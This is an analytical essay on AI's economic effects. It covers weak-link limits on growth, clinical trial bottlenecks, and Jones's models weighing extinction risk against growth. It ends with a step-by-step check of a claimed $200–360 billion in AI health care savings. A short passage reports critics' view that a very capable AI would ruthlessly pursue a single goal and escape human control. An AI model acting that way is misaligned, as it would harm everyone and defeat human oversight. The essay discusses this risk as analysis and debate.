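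In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Tonetti applied weak links to the whole economy. If machines could do a third of today's work, by value, in unlimited amounts, output would rise by only 18%, because people would still have to do the other two-thirds. The 18% figure assumes that one kind of work is a poor substitute for another (an elasticity of 0.3). At an elasticity of 0.5 the gain would be 50%, and at 0.75 output would more than triple. In their simulations, growth explodes only when machines take over the last tasks.

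Advocates reply that AI will reach those tasks sooner than economists expect. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, while the fastest scenario Jones considered has 13%. Bayesian Investor and Jones accept much of the same logic and disagree mainly about timing. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between the two camps largely to how seriously each takes bottlenecks.

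We can't settle the timing from history. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call heroic. Even a perfect record of tractors and spreadsheets would be weak evidence about AI that can run a whole project. Amodei expects AI to find ways around the obstacles over time, for example by replacing slow animal experiments with better tests on cells, which would turn a weak link into a task AI can speed up.

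New ideas also have to reach the public. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington, argues that ideas will keep meeting barriers to implementation even if a "country of geniuses" produces them. The number of human researchers has grown enormously, while American growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. That is evidence against a simple link between more researchers and faster growth, although ideas may also have become harder to find, and the extra researchers may have kept growth from slowing.

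### Proofs, proteins and patients

The largest advances of 2026 came in fields with the fewest physical steps, which fits the weak-link account well. One was OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, mentioned earlier, in mathematics, where a proof needs no laboratory or patients. Benjamin Jones says extremely capable AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics, because nearly all of the work is thinking.

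Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that AI can write and test code thousands of times without the physical tests that new drugs and computer chips need.

OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, a task that had usually required specialised biology software. Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. According to UA.News, about 11% of the designs attached to their targets in laboratory tests, so a laboratory would have to make and test about nine to find one that attaches. Attaching to a target is only an early step towards a drug, which must also reach the right tissue, do no serious harm and make patients better.

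Clinical trials still limit how fast medicine advances, though better drugs would shorten some of them. Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. The statistics support him, since the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. He also cites the COVID vaccines, which regulators cleared in nine months, and thinks two months would have been enough.

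A stronger drug doesn't always shorten a trial. The COVID vaccine trials were quick partly because the virus was everywhere, so enough unvaccinated volunteers soon fell ill to show whether the vaccines worked. In a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's in healthy 50-year-olds, few people in either group would fall ill for many years. Researchers could finish sooner only if they had an early sign in the blood or brain that reliably predicts the disease. Amodei makes the same point about ageing, and thinks such a marker may be the most important thing missing.

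Running many trials at once produces more new drugs but doesn't shorten any single trial. A treatment that needs three rounds of testing, each building on the last, fits easily into Amodei's five to ten years if each round takes one year, but needs twelve years if each takes four. His timetable is therefore more plausible for infections and fast-growing cancers than for the slow diseases of old age, which would have to be overcome for life expectancy to reach 150.

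### Growth against extinction

The offsets for self-driving cars and AI's carbon savings cancel only part of the gain. If AI killed everyone, it would cancel every gain and take away everything people already had. *Machines of Loving Grace* deliberately leaves out this possibility, so it lists gross rather than net benefits.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) asked how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting in exchange for faster growth. In his simplest case, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He values a year of an average American's life at six times what that person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of extinction is then as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gained, so using AI for another year is worthwhile. A 2% chance is as bad as losing 12%, which is more than the gain,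 so the best choice is to stop immediately.

As people get richer, each year of life becomes worth more to them, until the risk of extinction outweighs the gain from using AI. In Jones's model, how soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to them. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, people should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. If extra income loses value faster, as it does in many economists' models, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. Jones says the yearly risks of 1% and 2% are made up, so the 1-in-3 figure is not a recommendation.

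His second model treats extinction as a single gamble at the start. Let U be the total discounted wellbeing of everyone alive now and later, provided humanity survives. Then

Highest risk worth taking = 1 − (U without AI ÷ U with AI)

The table uses the case in which extra money loses value quickly. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average.

| What AI brings | U | Highest risk worth taking |
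|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no AI) | 325.0 | – |
| 10% growth | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| 10% growth and 3% longer lives | 346.8 | 6.3% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 350.0 | 7.1% |
| 10% growth and lives twice as long | 458.0 | 29% |

Jones did not calculate the row for 3% longer lives, which applies his formula to Keyfitz's estimate of how much ending cancer would lengthen life. Even unlimited wealth justifies only a 7.1% risk, because a person who already has plenty gains little from more. Doubling the length of life justifies a much larger risk, because extra years don't lose their value in the same way. So an advocate who accepts a large risk for AI's benefits is relying mainly on the medical promises, especially that of very long lives.

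Jones gets that 29% by assuming that the death rate would never improve without AI. If ordinary medicine would have halved it anyway, 50 years later than AI, the same formula gives about 20%. The weight he gives future generations matters even more. When he gives them much more weight and AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, even if extra money quickly becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If AI doesn't lengthen lives, giving future generations more weight pushes the acceptable risk towards zero, because extinction would then be a greater loss.

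Jones points out that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. He also leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until AI is less dangerous. Houlden added a pause option in a post titled *‘The AI Dilemma’*, and a 2025 correction showed that pausing first is the best choice in some cases. Waiting is easier to justify if the benefits would still be available later, though people who die in the meantime would miss them.

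The gains and the danger are linked because both come from AI becoming very capable, but they may arrive at different times. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) argues that weak links delay the benefits, because almost every step has to improve first, but can bring harm sooner, because breaking one step is enough. Someone could use an AI that excels only at software to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI had cured any disease.

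### Amodei's later warnings

Amodei returned to the risks in January 2026 in a 38-page essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports his warning of a "real danger" that superhuman AI will cause civilisation-scale damage unless people act quickly and carefully. Fortune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) found his remedies more valuable than his warnings. By June Amodei wrote that "the risks are clearly here". He called for binding rules, modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, that would require the most advanced AI models to go through technical testing, as aircraft do.

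Some critics think Amodei still understates the danger. He had described the idea that a very capable AI would ruthlessly pursue a single goal as a hidden assumption. A contributor to *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong discussion, replied that the idea was a carefully argued conclusion. If that conclusion is right, the 90% chance of control in the earlier example is much too high, and every promise on Amodei's list is less likely to come true.

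Quartz takes nearly the opposite view and treats the January essay partly as marketing. It describes a billionaire asking society to restrain a technology that his own company is racing to build, while presenting that company as the worried one. Anthropic benefits when people believe that AI will be immensely powerful, whether they are hopeful or afraid. Amodei anticipated this suspicion in 2024, when he gave the fear of sounding like a propagandist as one reason he and Anthropic had said little about AI's benefits. His commercial interest is a good reason to compare his estimates with those of people who don't share it, but it doesn't show whether his estimates are too high or too low.

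## Savings from AI in health care: checking a claim step by step

Amodei's medical promises depend on future AI, but other forecasters have estimated what existing AI could save. Sahni, Stein and colleagues (2023) estimated in *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending* that it could save the United States $200 billion to $360 billion a year in 2019 dollars, or 5–10% of national health spending. They thought health organisations could save this much within five years, using the technology of the time and without making care worse. Three of the four researchers worked for McKinsey, and the fourth, David Cutler, is a Harvard economist.

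Some later accounts leave out the lower figure. *AI's uncertain cost effects in health care* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, gives the saving as "up to $360 billion".

The claim is specific enough to check in seven steps:

1. Work out what would have happened without AI.
2. Take out money that only changes hands.
3. Take out savings that appear more than once.
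4. Find what must be true for all the savings to arrive.
5. Replace the assumed adoption rate with a realistic one.
6. Subtract the missing costs.
7. Compare the result with how past forecasts turned out.

Few of the adjustments come from measurements. Most are assumptions, and anyone who disagrees with one can change it and redo the sum.

### Rebuilding the total

Sahni and colleagues started from what each part of the health system earned in 2019, subtracted profits, and split the remaining costs into administration and medical care. They listed the areas of work where AI might help, such as patient safety or claims handling, and used their experience with health organisations to estimate a percentage saving for each. They then subtracted the yearly cost of running the AI.

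They did this for hospitals, physician groups and private insurers, and scaled the results to cover everyone else. They assumed that public insurers have 45% of private insurers' costs and can save at three-quarters of the rate. For other providers, such as dentists and home carers, they assumed 115% of physician groups' costs and half the savings rate. So $40 billion to $70 billion of the total has no separate evidence behind it.

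| Group | Costs in 2019, $ billion | Net saving, $ billion | From administration | From medical care | Main uses of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | 1,135 | 80–110 | 16–22 | 64–88 | Managing patients' care, handling claims, choosing providers |
| Hospitals | 1,096 | 60–120 | 24–48 | 36–72 | Operating rooms, staffing, supplies, patient safety |
| Physician groups | 711 | 20–60 | 10–30 | 10–30 | Scheduling, staffing, supplies |
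| Public insurers | 511 | 30–40 | 6–8 | 24–32 | Scaled from private insurers |
| Other providers | 817 | 10–30 | 5–15 | 5–15 | Scaled from physician groups |
| Total | 4,270 | 200–360 | 61–123 | 139–237 | |

The administration and medical care columns use rounded shares for each group, so they differ slightly from Sahni and colleagues' split of the total.

The paper shows its calculation for one area, patient safety in hospitals. A saving of 2–4% on $508 billion of medical labour should come to $10 billion to $20 billion, but the paper gives $15 billion to $25 billion. The difference may come from rounding or from savings on supplies.

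Some of their choices make the total more reliable than most. They subtract running costs and leave out marketing, whose gains are mostly transfers. They also say that their evidence is weaker than economists usually expect, because few experiments have measured AI's effect on health costs.

### What would have happened without AI

Sahni and colleagues measured the savings against 2019 costs. About half come from simplifying existing processes, such as checking insurance claims, and ordinary software was already simplifying some of those. Forecasters made a similar mistake around 2000, when they credited the web with savings on insurance claims that older electronic systems could have delivered. If we assume that ordinary software would have brought a fifth of the savings from simplifying existing processes anyway, the total falls by a tenth, to between $180 billion and $324 billion.

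In one of their case studies, an insurer used AI to find the members most likely to return to hospital, and its care managers contacted them. Readmissions in that group fell by about 55%, but Sahni and colleagues mention no comparison group. People picked out when they are very ill often improve without help, so the programme probably caused only part of the fall.

The 2019 baseline also makes the total too small in one respect. Sahni and colleagues left out generative AI, which they said would increase the savings. McKinsey's *Future of US healthcare* later put the possible improvement at 9–15% of national health spending. That estimate also counts cheaper places to treat patients, medical advances and new ways of organising care, so it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from better AI.

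### Who pays and who gains

The best recent evidence on transfers concerns AI scribes, which listen to a medical visit and draft the doctor's notes. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 238 doctors over two months. Doctors who had a scribe called Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than doctors without a scribe, while those who had Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change.

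Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a larger, non-randomised study of more than 1,800 clinicians with scribes at five institutions. They spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, a 10% cut, and saw half an extra patient a week. Doctors in the randomised trial also tended to report less exhaustion, as did those in a second trial that Consultant360 summarises. Less exhaustion is a benefit, but it does not lower health spending.

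Scribes also affect bills. Most American insurers pay doctors for each service, and they pay more when the notes record a more complicated visit. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, who adopted scribes with 867 who did not. It measured billing in relative value units, the points that Medicare, the public insurer for older people, uses to set fees. Adopters billed 1.81 more units a week, worth about $3,044 a year for each physician.

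That was an increase of 5.8%, according to UCSF, while visits rose 2.8%. So billing per visit rose about 2.9% (1.058 ÷ 1.028), and roughly half the extra revenue came from larger bills instead of more visits. The physicians chose whether to use a scribe, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the increase. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether the larger bills reflected extra services, work that doctors used to leave out of their notes, or exaggeration.

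Insurers have responded with automation of their own. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) report in *Policy brief* that in October 2025 Cigna began automatically lowering many claims for the most expensive types of visit by one level, unless the notes clearly supported the higher price. They also expect insurers to tighten audits and cut base rates, which would leave doctors who never adopted a scribe worse off than before. Owens (2026) writes of "bot wars" over billing and claims in *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care*.

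Suppose a hospital pays $3 million a year for AI tools and uses them to bill $10 million more for the same care. Insurers spend $2 million on software that rejects $6 million of the extra bills, and they pay the remaining $4 million. The hospital ends up $1 million better off and the insurers $6 million worse off. Together they have lost $5 million, the combined cost of their software. The tools are worth having only if they produce more than $5 million in saved staff time or better care.

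Hospitals and insurers disagree about how much AI has already added to bills. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* estimates that about $2.3 billion in extra spending may result from AI-assisted coding. Coding means turning medical notes into the categories that set the price. The association's report *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* says hospitals recorded more complex cases but not the extra care such patients normally need.

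The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) replies that patients really are sicker. It cites a rise of about 5% between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how ill a hospital's patients are. That is weak evidence, because the index depends on hospitals' own coding, and more aggressive coding would raise it too. The association's stronger point is that simpler treatments have moved out of hospitals, leaving the harder cases behind.

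Both associations have money at stake. But even if the insurers are right, the amount is small so far. Their estimate covers three years, according to HFMA (2026), an association of health finance managers, so it comes to under $0.8 billion a year, less than half a percent of the $200 billion in claimed savings.

Transfers matter more to the wording of the claim. Sahni and colleagues describe their total as a reduction in health spending, but most of the hospitals' share is a reduction in hospitals' costs. If hospitals save $60 billion and keep it, they free $60 billion of labour and supplies for other uses, but patients and insurers pay as much as before. Spending falls only if competition or negotiation forces prices down. Kocher, Zhao and Duffy argue in *Thinking About the Impact of AI on U.S. Health Care Costs* that AI will give patients better care but probably raise total spending in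 the short to medium term, because insurers mostly pay for each service and a few large firms dominate the hospital and insurance markets.

Some of the insurers' savings are also transfers. After the baseline correction, private and public insurers save $79 billion to $108 billion on medical care. An insurer that steers members to cheaper doctors may be paying less for the same work. One insurer in the case studies cut its medical costs by about 0.5% by using AI to find fraud and waste. Refusing to pay for an unnecessary scan saves society the cost of the scan, but rejecting a fraudulent bill for a scan that nobody performed only keeps the money with the insurer.

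No study divides these savings into real ones and transfers. If we assume that a quarter of them are transfers, the total falls by $20 billion to $27 billion, which leaves $160 billion to $297 billion.

### One readmission, three entries

The lists of AI uses for hospitals, physician groups and insurers all include preventing patients from returning to hospital. Suppose an insurer would have paid $15,000 for a second stay that would have cost the hospital $14,000 in staff and supplies. If AI prevents the stay, the hospital's costs fall by $14,000 and the insurer's by $15,000. Adding them gives $29,000, but society has saved only $14,000. The other $1,000 of the insurer's saving is profit that the hospital no longer earns.

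The costs that the percentages apply to have the same problem. The five groups' costs, excluding profits, add up to $4.27 trillion, but Americans spent about $3.8 trillion on health care in 2019. The sum is too large because 85% of private insurers' costs are medical, and most of that money goes to the hospitals and doctors in the other rows, so it is counted twice.

The overlap in the savings could be small or very large. If insurers' AI only prevented hospital stays and hospitals' AI only made the remaining stays cheaper, the overlap would be $3 billion to $9 billion, because each prevented stay would save 4–8% less once stays were that much cheaper. If insurers and providers were counting the same prevented stays and tests, the overlap could approach the insurers' entire savings of $79 billion to $108 billion.

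The published lists contain savings of both kinds. If another quarter of the insurers' medical savings are already counted under hospitals and doctors, the total falls by a further $20 billion to $27 billion, leaving $140 billion to $270 billion.

### Conditions that the savings share

Most of the savings will happen only if health organisations connect their data, someone gains by cutting costs, and the time that AI frees is used to cut paid hours or treat more patients.

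The scribe studies give an early measurement of the third condition. Clinicians at the five institutions saved about 80 minutes and saw half an extra patient over a five-day week. If a visit takes 30 minutes including its paperwork, they turned about a fifth of the saved time into visits. They did not spend significantly less time on records outside working hours. Some of the saved time may have gone into longer conversations with patients, which would improve care but not cut costs.

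David Chan, a physician and economist at Stanford, focuses on the second condition. In his 2024 *Comment on “The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending”*, he argues that American hospitals and doctors have not usually raised profits by cutting costs. When insurers pay for each service, a hospital that prevents a readmission loses the fee for it. Chan expects powerful groups to use AI for their own benefit, so even highly effective technology may not lower costs.

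The way AI has spread so far supports him. Owens describes a Peterson Health Technology Institute report that found hospitals have been quickest to adopt AI for administrative work such as billing, because it earns them money. Clinical uses have spread more slowly, partly because insurers have no suitable way to pay for them. In *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*, Hughes (2026) reports that Mehmet Oz, who runs the federal agency in charge of Medicare, expects AI to "turbocharge" billing and raise costs before it lowers them.

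### RAND's $81 billion

An earlier estimate depended on the same three conditions. In 2005, Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues at RAND estimated in *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* that replacing paper files with electronic records would eventually save American health care more than $81 billion a year, about 4% of health spending at the time. Of that, $77 billion would come from greater efficiency and $4 billion from fewer medication errors and side effects.

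Nextgov's *Rand pegs health IT savings at $81B a year* (2005) explains that the headline figure was the annual saving at the end of a fifteen-year adoption period. Health Imaging gives efficiency savings of $630 billion and costs of $120 billion, apparently for the whole period. Over fifteen years, the savings average $42 billion a year, about half the headline figure, and the costs average $8 billion.

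Health Imaging also names the companies that paid for the study: Cerner, GE Healthcare, Hewlett-Packard, Johnson & Johnson and Xerox. Cerner and GE Healthcare sold electronic record systems.

The researchers were open about their assumptions. Hillestad told the Senate Finance Committee in 2008 that the model assumed 90% adoption, systems that could exchange data, and hospitals and doctors who reorganised their work. At the time, about 4% of physicians had systems with some of the functions he had in mind. Many doctors held back because they might not receive the savings. Adoption rose rapidly only after Congress began paying hospitals to install the systems.

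RAND published its own review in 2013. Nextgov's *Where are the electronic health record savings?* (2013) reports RAND's conclusion that the promised savings had not arrived because the systems were "neither interconnected nor easy to use". Use of the systems had spread, but two of the other assumptions, that systems would be connected and that work would be reorganised, had largely failed.

In their slides on the review, Kellermann and Jones (2013) also note that health spending had grown from $2 trillion to $2.8 trillion. That growth is weak evidence against the predicted savings, because spending might have risen even faster without electronic records, and $81 billion is only 3% of $2.8 trillion. The review also came about halfway through the fifteen years, so savings that rose steadily would have reached only about $43 billion a year by then. Better evidence is that hospitals had bought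 systems that could not exchange data, which made many of the expected savings impossible.

The RAND experience suggests dividing the AI savings into two groups, administrative and medical. Administrative savings mostly stay with the organisation that makes them, as when an insurer needs fewer clerks and spends less on wages. Medical savings often reduce a provider's income, so they depend much more on how insurers pay for care. This division is rough, since a hospital that receives a fixed fee for each stay also gains by making the stay cheaper.

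After the earlier corrections, administration accounts for $55 billion to $111 billion and medical care for $85 billion to $159 billion. Suppose there is an even chance that payment rules change enough to make the medical savings worthwhile. The expected total is then:

- Low end: 55 + 0.5 × 85 = $98 billion
- High end: 111 + 0.5 × 159 = $190 billion

The even chance is an assumption.

### How many would use it

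Sahni and colleagues assume that adoption "reaches full scale", but they also estimate that fewer than 10% of health organisations had fully built AI into their work at the time. Going from there to full adoption in five years would be unusually fast.

Scribes are among the easiest AI tools to adopt, because the person who uses one benefits immediately. Even so, doctors in the randomised trial used them in only about 30% of visits. In the study of five institutions, only 32% of users turned theirs on for more than half of their visits, though those who did saved three times as much documentation time.

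The Cleveland Clinic did much better. According to *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, the clinic signed up about 80% of its outpatient clinicians within four months. A year later, established users were turning the scribe on in 70% of their visits. Multiplying the two percentages gives 56% of visits, which is probably slightly too high because the 70% leaves out clinicians who tried the scribe only a few times.

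Using adoption rates of 30% for the low end and 56% for the high end reduces the total to between $29 billion and $107 billion. Both rates were measured for scribes, so applying them to operating rooms or claims departments is an assumption. Using these rates does not count the payment problem twice, because they measure adoption of a tool that already pays for itself at many hospitals.

Adoption will probably keep rising after five years, as it did for electronic records. Doctors and hospitals may also adopt today's AI agents faster than tools that only draft text.

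### The missing costs

The published total subtracts running costs but not the one-off cost of introducing AI, which Sahni and colleagues estimate at 1 to 1.5 times a year's net savings. For the full claim, that would be $200 billion to $540 billion. The estimate includes specialist staff, computing power and cleaning up data, but not replacing a hospital's basic computer systems or training everyone to work differently, the parts that went wrong with electronic records.

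Hospitals pay these costs whether or not they achieve the savings, so the calculation should start with the claimed saving multiplied by the adoption rate. At the low end, with 30% adoption, that is $60 billion a year. If introducing AI costs 1.5 times that amount, and hospitals spread the cost over ten years, they pay $9 billion a year. At the high end, 56% adoption of a $360 billion saving gives $202 billion a year, and a one-off cost equal to one year's savings, also spread over ten years, is $20 billion a year. These figures are estimates from consultants' experience, not measurements.

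The cost of an AI scribe subscription can exceed the adopter's gains. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* gives prices from $99 to more than $600 a month for each physician, or about $1,200 to more than $7,200 a year. The $3,044 of extra billing that Holmgren and colleagues found would cover a subscription at the low end of this range but not at the high end.

A larger cost may come from the advice AI gives. *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) reports that, across 200 cases, language models recommended tests and referrals that cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians chose. Some of the extra tests might find illness earlier, so not all of the cost would be waste, and doctors need not follow every suggestion. The comparison is too far from everyday practice to give a national figure, so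 the calculation leaves this cost out.

### What remains

The table puts the adjustments in order, in billions of dollars a year.

| Step | Measured or assumed | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published claim | Consultants' estimates | 200 | 360 |
| Savings that ordinary software would have brought | Assumed | −20 | −36 |
| Transfers | Assumed | −20 | −27 |
| Savings that appear twice | Assumed | −20 | −27 |
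| Even chance that payment rules change | Assumed | −43 | −80 |
| Adoption of 30% or 56% | Measured for scribes, assumed for other uses | −68 | −84 |
| One-off costs over ten years | Consultants' estimates | −9 | −20 |
| Remaining saving | | 20 | 86 |

The expected saving combines two possible outcomes. The saving is $7 billion to $42 billion a year if payment rules stay as they are, and $33 billion to $131 billion if they change. Adoption matters about as much. With new payment rules and 90% adoption, the rate RAND assumed for electronic records, the total would be $99 billion to $211 billion a year. That is still only 50–59% of the published figures, because of the transfers, overlaps and one-off costs.

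Extra care could cancel all the savings. If following AI's advice raised national health spending by 0.5%, the increase would offset the low estimate of $20 billion in savings. A 2.3% increase would offset the high estimate of $86 billion.

Four of the six adjustments are assumptions, and all six lower the total. Cautious assumptions compound just as optimistic ones do. The calculation also leaves out generative AI's wider abilities and the value of better health. For someone who values patients' wellbeing as well as money, the result is probably too low.

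Past forecasts offer a check that does not depend on these guesses. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), by Bent Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester, compares forecasts with results for 2,062 public projects, including roads, railways, dams and power plants. Costs were about 39% higher than forecast on average. Benefits fell short by about 4% for roads and about 34% for railways.

Cutting the published claim by the same percentages would leave $132 billion to $346 billion, far more than the step-by-step result. The cut is too small because it is based on errors in forecasts. Road planners forecast how many drivers will use a road, but Sahni and colleagues calculated the savings if every organisation used AI, without forecasting how many would.

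Construction projects are also a doubtful guide to software. A hospital can try a program on one ward, fix it and copy it cheaply, or abandon it, whereas a half-built railway is useless. This suggests that losses will be smaller for AI than for railways. But hospital software often works only if staff reorganise their jobs, which a finished road doesn't require of its users, so the shortfalls in benefits may be larger.

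The earlier steps already allow for low adoption and failed conditions, so applying the railway shortfall to the remaining savings of $20–86 billion would count the same doubts twice. The steps do not allow for one-off costs running over budget. Raising those costs by 39% lowers the range to $17–79 billion a year, or about 0.4–2% of American health spending in 2019.
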